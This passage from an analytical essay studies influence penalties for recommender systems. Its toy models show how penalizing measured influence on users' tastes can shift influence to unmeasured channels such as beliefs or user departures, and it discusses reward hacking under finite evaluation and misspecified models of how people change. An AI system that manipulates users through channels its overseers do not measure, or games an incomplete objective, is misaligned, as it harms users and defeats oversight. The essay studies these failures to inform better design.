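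D would register only half of this divergence. In this model, engagement is proportional to opinion multiplied by stance. For the first reader, an item with a stance of 1 is worth 0.26 more after ten steps than under the initial opinion. For the second reader, every item has a stance of 0 and so is worth nothing under any opinion. D therefore stays at zero while that reader moves to the other extreme. Comparing the spread of opinions would reveal both movements, and comparing correlations between opinions on different subjects would show whether those opinions had begun to align.

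An estimator that simulates each user separately leaves out the influence people have on each other. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that showing everyone a more varied feed may do little to reduce polarization if people mostly talk to others who agree with them. A recommender may also change one person, who then persuades ten friends. An experiment that assigns individuals at random will underestimate this effect if some of the friends are in the comparison group. Assigning whole communities at random would avoid most of the problem.

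### After the simulation ends

Carroll and colleagues trained their human-dynamics model on histories ten steps long. A short horizon leaves out slow changes and undercounts late ones. Suppose a changed taste adds 0.5 to D at every step it lasts. Over ten steps, it adds 5 if it begins at the first step but only 0.5 if it begins at the last, even if the person keeps it for years.

Early results can also be misleading. In one case that Shashidhar and colleagues simulate, two groups each make up 50 percent of users, and both begin by visiting more often. At that stage, one group would have to make up more than 53.2 percent of users for the other to be lost. That threshold depends on how often each group visits, and it falls to 49 percent as the first group's visits increase faster than the second's. The trend then reverses, and the second group eventually disappears. A forecast that stopped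 before the reversal would have predicted that the platform would keep everyone.

The lack of any detectable change in party allegiance on X may have a similar explanation. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. Nobody has tested this on X, but a platform could do so by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on a baseline feed for a year or more and surveying that group and other users at intervals.

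### Influence already in the baseline

An estimator measures change relative to a baseline, so it misses any effect that earlier recommendations have already had on that baseline. Among participants who began with X's chronological feed, 8.0 percent of those who stayed on it followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. If a researcher later used it as the baseline for the people who switched, posts from accounts they had followed because of the algorithm would be treated as posts they would have seen without it.

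Random recommendations don't fully solve the problem, because they reproduce a site's mix of content, which earlier recommenders may have shaped. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators shift toward formats and topics that earn high engagement, such as sensational or emotionally charged ones.

Gauthier and colleagues detected the effect on X because a minority of users had chosen the chronological feed before the study. Without such a group, a platform could randomly assign new users to a feed before they build up a history. To measure the effect on creators, it would also need an archive of what the site offered before the recommender was introduced, or a comparable site that never had a recommender.

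### Channels left out on purpose

Some of these omissions are oversights, while others, such as the natural baseline, are deliberate exemptions. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and a designer who shares that view might also leave beliefs out of the estimate, even if they were easy to measure.

Users' departures could belong in either category. A penalty for losing users would discourage a recommender from driving out a minority, but would also give it a reason to keep users who would be better off leaving. A designer might reasonably exclude departures for that reason, which is different from using a simulation in which nobody can leave.

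A channel left out by oversight can be added to the estimate, but adding one left out deliberately would penalize influence that the designer considers legitimate. Exempting a channel, however, exempts all influence through it, which can include influence that people would object to. Suppose an estimator ignores any change in belief that comes from accurate reporting. A recommender could then show someone only accurate reports of crimes by immigrants, and the resulting change in belief would count as zero. It therefore makes sense to measure exempt channels even when they carry no penalty.

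### Does the estimator need to cover every channel?

A defender of the penalty can argue that the estimator has to cover only the kinds of influence that raise the system's score, because training favors only those. For example, if a change in mood has no effect on clicks, training a recommender on clicks doesn't reward it for causing that change.

D fits this argument fairly well. After the reader's attitude to immigration reversed, D stayed at zero only while the recommender gained nothing from the change, and it rose as soon as the reader picked a story that suited the new attitude. A model trained on clicks can also pick up changes that its designer didn't think to include. If a false belief about crime makes someone click on more crime stories, the network can predict those clicks only by inferring a stronger taste for crime stories, so D will rise even though the model doesn't represent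 beliefs about crime.

Departures are the clearest exception. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, they more than double the score without affecting D. A system can also influence people without being rewarded for it. Krueger and colleagues caution that a behavior may still happen incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. The recommender in *Stay or Stray* loses its minority users even though its training does not account for future visits.

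Designers also can't easily know in advance which channels of influence will increase the system's reward. For example, a designer who left beliefs out of the model has no estimate of whether changing people's beliefs will bring them back more often next year.

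## Does penalizing visible influence push it elsewhere?

Penalizing visible influence can push it elsewhere when the system can gain the same points through either a channel that the estimator covers or one that it misses. On the imaginary news site with 100 readers, losing 25 of the wide readers raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, and narrowing the wide readers' interests raised it by 10. Doing both would raise it by only 11.7, so losing readers adds just 1.7 points once interests have narrowed. If a penalty prevents the narrowing but ignores departures, losing readers adds the full 5 points, about three times as much.

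Relocation is a rise in influence through unseen channels caused by penalizing influence through seen ones. Similarly, when a platform rule blocks one tactic, people who game the rules switch to a neighboring one, which *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) calls adjacent substitution. The larger reward for losing readers does not by itself determine how many readers the site will lose, or whether total influence will rise or fall. Both also depend on how much effort each kind of influence takes and how much using one reduces the gain from the other.

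### Two channels and one penalty

Let a be the amount of influence through a seen channel, such as changes in readers' tastes, and b the amount through an unseen one, such as changes in their beliefs. Suppose training finds the values of a and b that maximize

15(a + b) − ½(a + b)² − ½a² − b²

The first term is the engagement that influence brings in, at 15 points per unit through either channel. The second is a diminishing return that the channels share. Readers have limited time for the site, so the more one channel has raised engagement, the less the other can add. The last two terms are the losses from using each channel, such as clicks lost today by showing stories for their later effects.

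At the maximum, a slight increase in either kind of influence leaves the score unchanged, so both derivatives are zero:

15 − (a + b) − a = 0

15 − (a + b) − 2b = 0

The solution is a = 6 and b = 3, for a total of 9. A penalty of 2.5a² subtracts a further 5a from the left side of the first equation and leaves the second unchanged, which gives a = 1.5 and b = 4.5, for a total of 6. With an unlimited penalty, a is 0 and b is 5. Both penalties reduce total influence, but unseen influence rises by half under the first and by two thirds under the second, compared with no penalty. A designer who looked only at a would see a 75 percent reduction from the first penalty, although total influence had fallen by a third.

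The second equation gives b = 5 − a/3, so each unit removed from a adds one third of a unit to b. This holds whatever form the penalty takes. A flat penalty of 7.5 points per unit of visible influence would also give a = 1.5 and b = 4.5, and so would a hard cap of 1.5 on a, like Kanwal and Tran's budget.

Suppose a unit of seen influence does one unit of harm and a unit of unseen influence does h. Removing one unit of seen influence, a, adds a third of a unit of unseen influence, so it prevents one unit of harm and adds h/3. The penalty therefore does net harm only if unseen influence is more than three times as harmful per unit. Changes in taste and changes in belief have no natural common unit, so the model's unit is scaled so that the first small amount of influence through either channel adds 15 points of engagement per unit. The threshold of three applies to harm per unit on this scale.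 A small change in belief might bring in as much engagement as a large change in taste, and the two would then count as equal amounts of influence.

### Substitutes, independent channels and complements

The shared term causes influence to move elsewhere. Without it, the unpenalized system has a = 15 and b = 7.5. A penalty of 2.5a² reduces a to 2.5. However large the penalty becomes, b stays at 7.5, because the gain from changing beliefs no longer depends on how much tastes have changed.

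More generally, write F for the score before the penalty. Near the maximum, a small change in a changes b by

db/da = F_ab / |F_bb|

where F_ab is the effect of an extra unit of a on the gain from an extra unit of b, and |F_bb| is how quickly the gain from b shrinks as b grows. In the first model these are −1 and 3. The sign of F_ab determines whether relocation happens. Economists make the same distinction between tasks, and Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, summarize it in terms of effort: tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

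Two channels of influence are complements if each makes the other more effective. A reader who develops a taste for crime stories may read enough of them to conclude that crime is rising, and this belief may make the next crime story more interesting. Replacing ½(a + b)² with ½(a − b)² in the model makes the channels complements. A penalty on changes in taste then also reduces changes in belief, even though the estimator doesn't measure beliefs.

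| Relationship between channels | No penalty | Penalty of 2.5a² | Unlimited penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | a = 6, b = 3 | a = 1.5, b = 4.5 | a = 0, b = 5 |
| Independent | a = 15, b = 7.5 | a = 2.5, b = 7.5 | a = 0, b = 7.5 |
| Complements | a = 12, b = 9 | a = 3, b = 6 | a = 0, b = 5 |

It's often hard to tell which row a real pair of channels belongs in, and this may change over time. Tastes and beliefs might reinforce each other while a reader is new to the site, then compete once they have no more time to give it. The layout of the feed can matter too. If one story changes tastes and another changes beliefs, they compete for a limited number of places, but if the same story does both, removing it reduces both kinds of influence. The estimator can't determine which row applies, because finding the sign of F_ab requires measuring the unseen channel at least once.

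### When the unseen channel is cheap

Suppose the system loses ¼b² for changing beliefs, instead of b², and the channels are again substitutes. Under the penalty of 2.5a², a is about 0.8 and b is about 9.5. The total of 10.3 is higher than the first system's total with no penalty.

The penalty still reduces the second system's influence, though that comparison might suggest otherwise. Without the penalty, the system would have had a = 3.75 and b = 7.5, for a total of 11.25, so the reduction is only 9 percent. The penalty can also do net harm more easily now. Each unit it removes from a adds two thirds of a unit to b, so it does net harm if unseen influence is more than one and a half times as harmful as visible influence. A company that replaces an unpenalized recommender with a penalized chatbot could be in a similar position if conversation makes beliefs easier to change. To judge the penalty,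 the company would have to compare the chatbot with an unpenalized version of the same chatbot.

If unseen influence reduces the system's objective by cb², the fraction that relocates is 1/(1 + 2c). As c approaches zero, this fraction approaches one, and total influence approaches 15 whatever the penalty. Seen influence would then be small even without a penalty, because the system can get the same engagement through unseen influence with a smaller reduction in its objective. At c = 0.01, for example, the unpenalized system's seen influence (a) is about 0.3 and its unseen influence (b) is about 14.4.

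Total influence can even rise if seen influence uses up more of the shared resource than unseen influence does. Suppose a unit of changed taste earns 27 points but takes up twice as much of a reader's time as a unit of changed belief, so the score is

27a + 15b − ½(2a + b)² − ½a² − ¼b²

Without a penalty, seen influence (a) is 3 and unseen influence (b) is 6. Eliminating seen influence raises b to 10, because each unit removed makes room for more than one unit of unseen influence. Total influence therefore rises from 9 to 10. It fell in the first model, but that result depended on the assumption that both channels drew equally on readers' time.

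### Paying for what can be measured

Economists met the same problem in designing pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

In their model, a worker chooses an amount of effort t₁ for a measured task and t₂ for an unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement has no random error, the best rate is

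α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from an extra unit of each kind of effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. The employer should pay less for measured work than it is worth when the tasks are substitutes, and more when they are complements.

The same reasoning applies to penalizing measured harm as to rewarding measured work. Suppose the designer values the score F minus the harm from influence, which is h₁ per unit of seen influence and h₂ per unit of unseen influence. In the first two-channel model, the best penalty per unit of seen influence is h₁ − h₂/3. If both harms are 6, the best penalty is 4, so a designer who ignored relocation and set it at 6 would penalize too heavily. The best penalty falls to zero when unseen influence is three times as harmful as seen influence, and beyond that point the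 designer would do better to reward seen influence. If the channels are complements, as in the third row of the table, the best penalty is h₁ + h₂/3, which is more than the harm from seen influence alone.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known case, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful. The contractor splits attention between speed and these unmeasured qualities, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured qualities get none. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this type has no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to speed.

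The corresponding model of influence has no separate costs for the two channels, so the score is 15(a + b) − ½(a + b)². The score depends only on the total and is highest when the total is 15, however it is divided. Even a tiny penalty on a would then move all 15 units to b. This doesn't mean the designer should drop the penalty. The fixed wage works under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some work willingly and will divide it as the employer asks. A recommender trained on engagement has no equivalent motive, and without the penalty its training would still reward influence through both channels. Ceasing to reward engagement would be closer to a fixed wage.

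Some of the paper's other assumptions matter less for influence. It assumes that pay is a linear function of measured performance and that the worker chooses how to divide effort once, at the start. Training involves no wage, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't need the worker to dislike risk. Substitution requires only that training finds a high-scoring combination and that using one channel reduces the gain from using the other. But they also assume that each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, which may be wrong for influence because persuading the first few members of a group can make the rest easier to persuade. In that case, a moderate penalty might have little effect on the unseen channel, and a slightly larger one might cause a sudden switch to it.

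Their analysis of outside activities suggests a more hopeful possibility. If an employer forbids personal phone calls and leaves the pay rate unchanged, all the time employees would have spent on calls goes to their work. A recommender may also have useful ways to raise its score. We can add a third quantity, q, for improvements in how well it finds stories that readers already want. These improvements earn 15 points per unit, cost ½q², and share the same diminishing return. Without a penalty, a and q are each about 4.3 and b is about 2.1. When an unlimited penalty removes a, q rises to 6 and b to 3. Each unit of visible influence removed now adds two fifths of a unit to useful improvements and one fifth to unseen influence. When the system had no useful alternative, it added one third of a unit to unseen influence.

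Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Dividing tasks this way would be difficult for a recommender, since a single story can affect both tastes and beliefs.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the theory to AI systems that divide a fixed amount of a resource, such as computation, among several qualities of their output. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more than their ideal share, and typically get less. Suppose a chatbot has 10 units of effort to divide between being accurate, which its developer measures, and not making users dependent on it, which the developer doesn't. The two matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the ideal division is 5 and 5. If the evaluation accounts for half of what drives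 the chatbot's behavior, and gives accuracy its true weight, the chatbot spends 8 units on accuracy and 2 on avoiding dependence.

It is reasonable to describe computation as a fixed budget, but influence has no fixed total, which is why it could fall from 9 to 5 in the first model. Wang and Huang compare the outcome with an ideal division of effort, so their theorem doesn't show that adding a measure makes the outcome worse than having none. They acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. The complements in the earlier table have a similar effect.

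### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when an objective omits some of what people care about. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase indefinitely, and each has a lowest possible value. One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

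Suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero, and the site starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, and 7 for each of the other two, for a total value of 16. Training then maximizes only revenue and engagement quality. Total value first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as training continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

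Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, so if one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use those resources to raise an attribute that counts. Under that assumption, training with an influence penalty would seem to push unseen influence as high as it can go. The assumption fails in the first two-channel model, where unseen influence stops at 5 because any more would lose the system more engagement than it gained.

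That assumption is often false for influence on people. Some changes in people don't affect clicks, and others reduce them. For example, a reader may stop reading if the recommender convinces them that all news is false. The theorem applies better to changes that keep raising engagement, such as growing dependence on the site.

The theorem also doesn't show whether adding an attribute to the objective makes the omitted ones worse. In the recommender example it can't, because the omitted attributes end at zero either way. Maximizing revenue alone gives a final total value of 10. Adding engagement quality raises the total to 14.1, and adding diversity as well raises it to 17.3, while well-being, which is never included, stays at zero.

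A second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective eventually reduces value below any given level. For any level of value, the feasible combinations of attributes that are better than that level must form a closed and bounded set, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) questions whether these conditions explain when optimizing a simplified measure does harm. In one of Neth's examples, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the objective counts only happiness. Optimization always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, so total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Neth also objects that the first condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although an incomplete objective can do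 harm in those cases too.

Both objections matter for influence. A site can't lose more readers than it has, and a reader's confidence in a false claim can't exceed 100 percent. The damage from any one channel may therefore have a limit, though damage at that limit could still be unacceptable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, provided the objective correctly values the remaining attributes. An influence penalty is meant to do something similar for people's preferences and beliefs. But the attributes that most need protection are the ones nobody has thought to list, and a designer can't easily protect those.

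Their other remedy is to revise the objective repeatedly, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. They prove that this helps if those attributes can be ranked, the system wastes no resources and its changes are slow enough for people to respond. For a news site, this could mean surveying readers, finding that their beliefs have shifted, and adding beliefs to the penalty. In the first two-channel model, adding a penalty of 2.5b² to the existing one reduces b from 4.5 to 1.6. Seen influence rises from 1.5 to 1.9 as some influence moves back, but the total falls from 6 to about 3.5. Changes that take years to appear would be harder to correct this way, since the system could influence many readers before any survey detected a change.

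Even a penalty that covers every channel can fail if it weighs them badly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider objectives that include everything people care about but may misjudge the trade-offs. If the range of possible outcomes is bounded, any outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse is optimal under some such objective. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it could sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They show that such objectives exist but don't estimate how often training would produce them. A penalty on influence could have the same fault if it gave too little weight to changes in belief. With 0.025b² in place of 2.5b², the estimator would cover both channels, but b would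 fall only from 4.5 to 4.4.

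## What if the model of how people change is wrong?

An estimator can include a channel of influence and still mispredict how people respond to it. For example, a news site's designer might track readers' interest in crime stories but expect it to grow half as fast as it does. Some errors like this shrink as data accumulate, but more data of the same kind can't remove misspecification, which is a mismatch between a model's assumed form and reality. Misspecification can enter an influence penalty through the choice model, which infers preferences from clicks, or through the human-dynamics model, which predicts how preferences will change.

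### Different preferences behind the same clicks

An estimator can miss a real change in taste because it can't use clicks alone to separate the strength of people's tastes from the consistency of their choices, measured by β. The earlier reader, with weights of 0.4 for sensational stories and 0.6 for dry ones and a β of 4, picks the dry story as often as a reader with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and a β of 1. If a recommender gradually turned the first reader into the second, the gap between the two weights would grow from 0.2 to 0.8 while the click rate stayed the same. An estimator that assumed a constant β of 4 would estimate zero influence.

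The opposite error is also possible. Clearer headlines might raise β by making the stories easier to tell apart. If β rises from 1 to 4 while the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6, the share of dry picks rises, and an estimator that held β at 1 would attribute that increase to a large change in taste.

An error in β matters less if it is the same for everyone. Doubling the assumed β halves every inferred weight, and therefore every term in Carroll and colleagues' training score, so the policies keep their ranking. A hard limit on change is more sensitive to the error, because halving the estimated changes doubles the real change that the limit allows.

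Carroll and colleagues point out another ambiguity, which is that different probability distributions over preferences can predict the same clicks. A network that assigns probability 1 to a reader having equal weights makes the same prediction as one that assigns probability 0.5 each to weights of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). They restrict the network's output to mixtures of a few bell-shaped curves, and in their simulation this was enough to recover preferences well.

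The researchers also tested the estimator with a wrong choice model. Their simulated users choose more consistently when they hold some preferences than when they hold others, and the researchers gave the estimator the wrong values of β, which measures this consistency. The estimator still predicted preferences about as well as a benchmark with access to the true dynamics, but larger errors in β made the results worse.

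Reducing the error in β also improved predictions of clicks that the network had not seen in training. A real site can measure the accuracy of such predictions, so Carroll and colleagues suggest using it to choose between choice models. This check would catch many errors, but it would miss the reader whose tastes strengthened while β fell, because the wrong model predicts that reader's click rate perfectly. Their test also kept the logit formula and varied only β, so it doesn't cover people who choose in some other way.

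### People who react to the recommender

People may also click with future recommendations in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online lab experiment in which participants changed their behavior when they believed it would get them better recommendations. Even older participants, who might be expected to be naive about algorithms, did this. A reader who enjoys sensational stories might skip them to keep them from filling the feed, and an estimator that assumed clicks simply reflect tastes would underestimate how much the reader likes them.

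People may also click less because they notice that the recommendations are changing them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models an opinion as a number between −1 and 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, their current one and the stance of the recommended item. Without a click, the opinion drifts back toward the original. In the paper's main numerical example, the three weights are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55, the person starts at −1, and every item has a stance of 1.

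A passive user, who clicks on everything, ends up with an opinion of 0.375. A reactive user checks their opinion every eight steps and, if it has moved by 0.1 or more, clicks three fewer times in the next eight. The reactive user soon settles at two clicks in every eight steps. Those two clicks raise the opinion to about 0.32, and the six steps without clicks bring it back to about −0.99. An estimator that assumes users are passive would predict a large, lasting change of opinion and steady use of the site. With reactive users, there would be almost no lasting change of opinion, and clicks would fall by three quarters.

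People who ignore recommendations can still be influenced through friends who follow the recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), by the same researchers, adds a social network to the model. Suppose a person who starts at −1 never clicks, but everyone they listen to has settled at 0.375. With the same weights as before, that person's opinion moves to about −0.39. Their log contains no clicks, so an estimator that works from individual logs can't detect the change. Both papers are theoretical and don't establish how many real users behave this way.

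### What old logs leave open

Even if the choice model is right, the logs may contain too little information about a new policy. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from enough different policies to avoid this, but they warn that estimates can be less accurate when a new policy differs greatly from the old ones.

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, describe a simple case in which no one can tell from the logs which model of how readers change is right. Suppose the change in readers is a·s + b·n, where s is the share of sensational stories and n is the number of phone notifications per day. If the site has varied s but never sent a notification, every value of b fits the logs equally well.

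When several sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, a common method chooses the smallest, which sets b to zero. Xue and Sun use this method in an experiment on credit scoring, where applicants may change their features in response to the scoring rule. In their data, the rule changes for only two of the nine features. The method estimates the responses to those two changes correctly and sets the other seven responses to zero, as if applicants never changed those features. With the same default, an influence penalty would not count notifications, and training could then add them for as long as they raised engagement.

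Data from before a system's release have a similar limit. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, give the example of a pessimistic diagnosis that makes patients sicker. If a proportion p would have got worse anyway, the diagnosis raises this to p + a(1 − p), where a is the strength of the effect. When a is known, data from undiagnosed patients are enough to estimate how well a classifier will perform once in use. But if p is 0.4 and a is known only to be between 0.1 and 0.3, the proportion after diagnosis could be anywhere from 46 to 58 percent, and more records of undiagnosed patients would not narrow that range.

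### A small error in the logs, a large one after training

Let θ be how strongly a recommender promotes crime stories. Past recommenders used values from 0 to 1. Readers' interest in crime shifts by θ², but the designer's model predicts a shift of θ. The two agree at 0 and 1, and between those values they never differ by more than 0.25. The training score is

6θ − ½θ² − 2 × (estimated shift)

where the first two terms are the gain in engagement. With an estimated shift of θ, the score is highest when 6 − θ − 2 = 0, so training chooses θ = 4. The designer expects a shift of 4 and a score of 8. The true shift is 16, which makes the true score 24 − 8 − 32 = −16.

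| Method | θ | True shift | Score using the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty with the right model | 1.2 | 1.44 | 3.6 |
| Penalty with the wrong model | 4 | 16 | −16 |
| No penalty | 6 | 36 | −54 |

The wrong penalty is much better than none, since it reduces the shift from 36 to 16. But the site would have done better to promote nothing. This was hard to predict from the logs, where the model's error is at most 0.25, because the error grows to 12 at the value reached in training.

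A simple precaution is to keep the new recommender within the range of the old ones. If θ can't exceed 1, training with the same wrong model chooses θ = 1, which has a true score of 3.5, nearly as good as the 3.6 available with the right model. The cap does more harm if the designer's model is correct. If the shift really were θ, the cap would reduce the best score from 8 to 3.5.

### How much a wrong model can cost

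*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) studies the general version of this procedure. A designer releases a varied set of predictors, fits a model of how people respond to them, and chooses the predictor that would do best if the fitted model were true. The paper proves a limit on how much worse this choice can be than the best one available.

The argument is short. Let R(θ) be the true expected loss of predictor θ, and let M(θ) be the loss that the fitted model predicts. Suppose the two never differ by more than e. Let θ₁ be the predictor with the lowest predicted loss, and θ₀ the one with the lowest true loss. Then

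R(θ₁) ≤ M(θ₁) + e ≤ M(θ₀) + e ≤ R(θ₀) + 2e

The middle step holds because θ₁ has the lowest predicted loss, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. Trusting the model therefore adds at most 2e to the designer's loss.

Lin and Zrnic divide e into statistical error and misspecification error. The statistical error comes from the limited sample, and for a broad class of models it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The misspecification error is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

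One of the paper's examples shows that a wrong model can do little harm. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the published forecast, and the forecaster's model leaves out the θ² term. Suppose μ is 0.1 and η is 0.2. With unlimited data on forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forecaster would publish 0.75, for an expected squared error of 0.219. A forecast of 1 would have the lowest expected error, 0.200. The fitted model's predicted loss is never off by more than 0.05, so the theorem limits the extra error to 0.1. The actual extra error is about 0.019.

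The crime-story recommender's model also leaves out a squared term, but its guarantee is far weaker because the theorem requires e to cover every policy that training could choose. Errors in the shift count double in the score, so e is 0.5 if θ stays between 0 and 1, and the designer can lose at most 1 point by using the model. If θ can go up to 6, e is 60 and the limit is 120 points. The actual loss of 19.6 points is well within that limit, but the limit is too loose to help the designer decide whether to use the model.

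The limit also applies to an average over people. Suppose 98 percent of users respond as the model predicts, 2 percent respond arbitrarily, and losses run from −1 to 1. Lin and Zrnic's result then limits the extra average loss from misspecification to 0.08. Within that limit, each person in the 2 percent could suffer a serious loss while everyone else suffers almost none. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model may represent some demographic groups badly.

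More efficient statistics don't solve the problem. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) improves the way the plug-in method fits its model and shows how to calculate confidence intervals for the resulting choice. Those intervals are centered on the best choice according to the misspecified model. With enough data, a designer in the crime-story example could be almost certain that the answer was close to 4, when the right answer was 1.2. The paper also shows that the two answers are close when the misspecification is mild and the loss function is sufficiently curved, but the designer can't tell from a confidence interval whether the misspecification is mild.

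### Planning for the worst case

A designer who can't be sure of the model can choose the policy with the lowest worst-case loss across a set of models. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) presents this as an answer to misspecification. In Xue and Sun's version, the set contains every model whose predictions lie within a chosen distance, or radius, of those of the designer's model. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the set contains the true model, the policy's true loss can't exceed the worst-case loss the designer calculated.

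That guarantee can hold without improving the decision. Suppose individual readers' shifts follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error in the logs, 0.25, then corresponds to a radius of about 0.03. A designer who used that radius would add 0.25 to the estimated shift of every policy, and training would still choose θ = 4. A radius of 72 would be large enough to include the truth at θ = 4, but it would add 12 to the estimate for every policy. Training would again choose 4, this time with a correct forecast of a disastrous score. In Xue and Sun's illustration, by contrast, worst-case planning does favor weaker actions, because the possible loss grows with the strength of the action.

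The set can improve the decision here only if it widens as policies move away from the logs. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) allows this by letting the set depend on the decision. If the crime-story designer assumes that the true shift could be up to k times the estimate, planning for the worst case has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight by k.

| Largest multiple allowed (k) | θ chosen | Score if the shift is θ² | Score if the shift is θ |
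|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −16 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | −4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the estimate is enough to avoid harm, but loses 2 points if the original model was right. Tripling it makes the recommender useless. The logs from 0 to 1 provide no evidence about which multiple to use.

Xue and Sun acknowledge that the radius is hard to choose in advance, and suggest either listing the models the designer wants protection against or testing candidates on a small sample from the population of interest. In their credit-scoring experiments, worst-case planning helped when the model was moderately or badly wrong, but the ordinary method did better when the model was right. In another experiment, on invented data with a majority and a minority group, worst-case planning narrowed the gap in losses between the groups but raised the average loss.

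Using Kullback–Leibler divergence also excludes some possibilities, however large the radius. Every model in the set must give zero probability to any event that has zero probability in the designer's model. If simulated users can never leave the site, no model in the set includes departures, so the worst case doesn't include them either.

### Collecting the missing data

A designer can instead try new policies and measure what happens. Lin and Zrnic's method starts this way, using predictors that differ enough to reveal a range of responses. When the designer is measuring influence on people, however, the experiment also influences them.

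The next table shows the effect of spreading experiments evenly over wider ranges of θ in the crime-story example. The designer still fits a straight line that starts at zero, but now uses least squares, which minimizes the average squared error.

| Range tried | Fitted shift | θ chosen | True score | Average shift during the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.75θ | 4.5 | −23.6 | 0.3 |
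| 0 to 2 | 1.5θ | 3 | −4.5 | 1.3 |
| 0 to 3 | 2.25θ | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 0 to 6 | 4.5θ | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Over the narrowest range, the least-squares line fits the logs better on average than the original estimate of θ, but it leads to a worse decision. Trying values up to 3 gives a nearly optimal score, but the experiment causes an average shift about twice the 1.44 that the best policy causes. Trying every value up to 6 causes much more influence and still gives a poor answer, because a straight line fitted to the whole range overestimates the shift from small values of θ. Collecting more data over the same range wouldn't reduce this misspecification error.

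A more flexible model might recover the true curve. One with a squared term would do so if the data from 0 to 1 were perfectly accurate. But real data are noisy, and small errors in a curve fitted up to 1 can become large at 4. Lin and Zrnic expect that flexible models such as neural networks could reduce misspecification when samples are large.

Other methods learn from the measured results of each policy instead of modeling how people respond. This avoids errors from a misspecified model but can require far more data. For one such method that Lin and Zrnic discuss, halving a predictor's error takes about 64 times as much data if the predictor has five adjustable parameters, and about 2,000 times as much if it has ten. Halving the statistical error of a fitted model takes about four times as much. In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the error of a linear model fitted to a partly quadratic response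 quickly leveled off, while the model-free method they tested improved slowly.

### Simulated people

Language models that imitate users let developers test risky policies without exposing real people to them. Developers already use these models to improve recommenders. In *More Than a Score* (2026), for example, a simulated user comments on each proposed item, and the system revises its recommendations in response. The value of such experiments depends on whether simulated users respond as people do.

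*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks involving AI agents. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike in style, and rarely expressed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators gave more positive feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tests 24 simulators on coding and writing. These simulators missed some common human behaviors and produced some behaviors that real users did not show.

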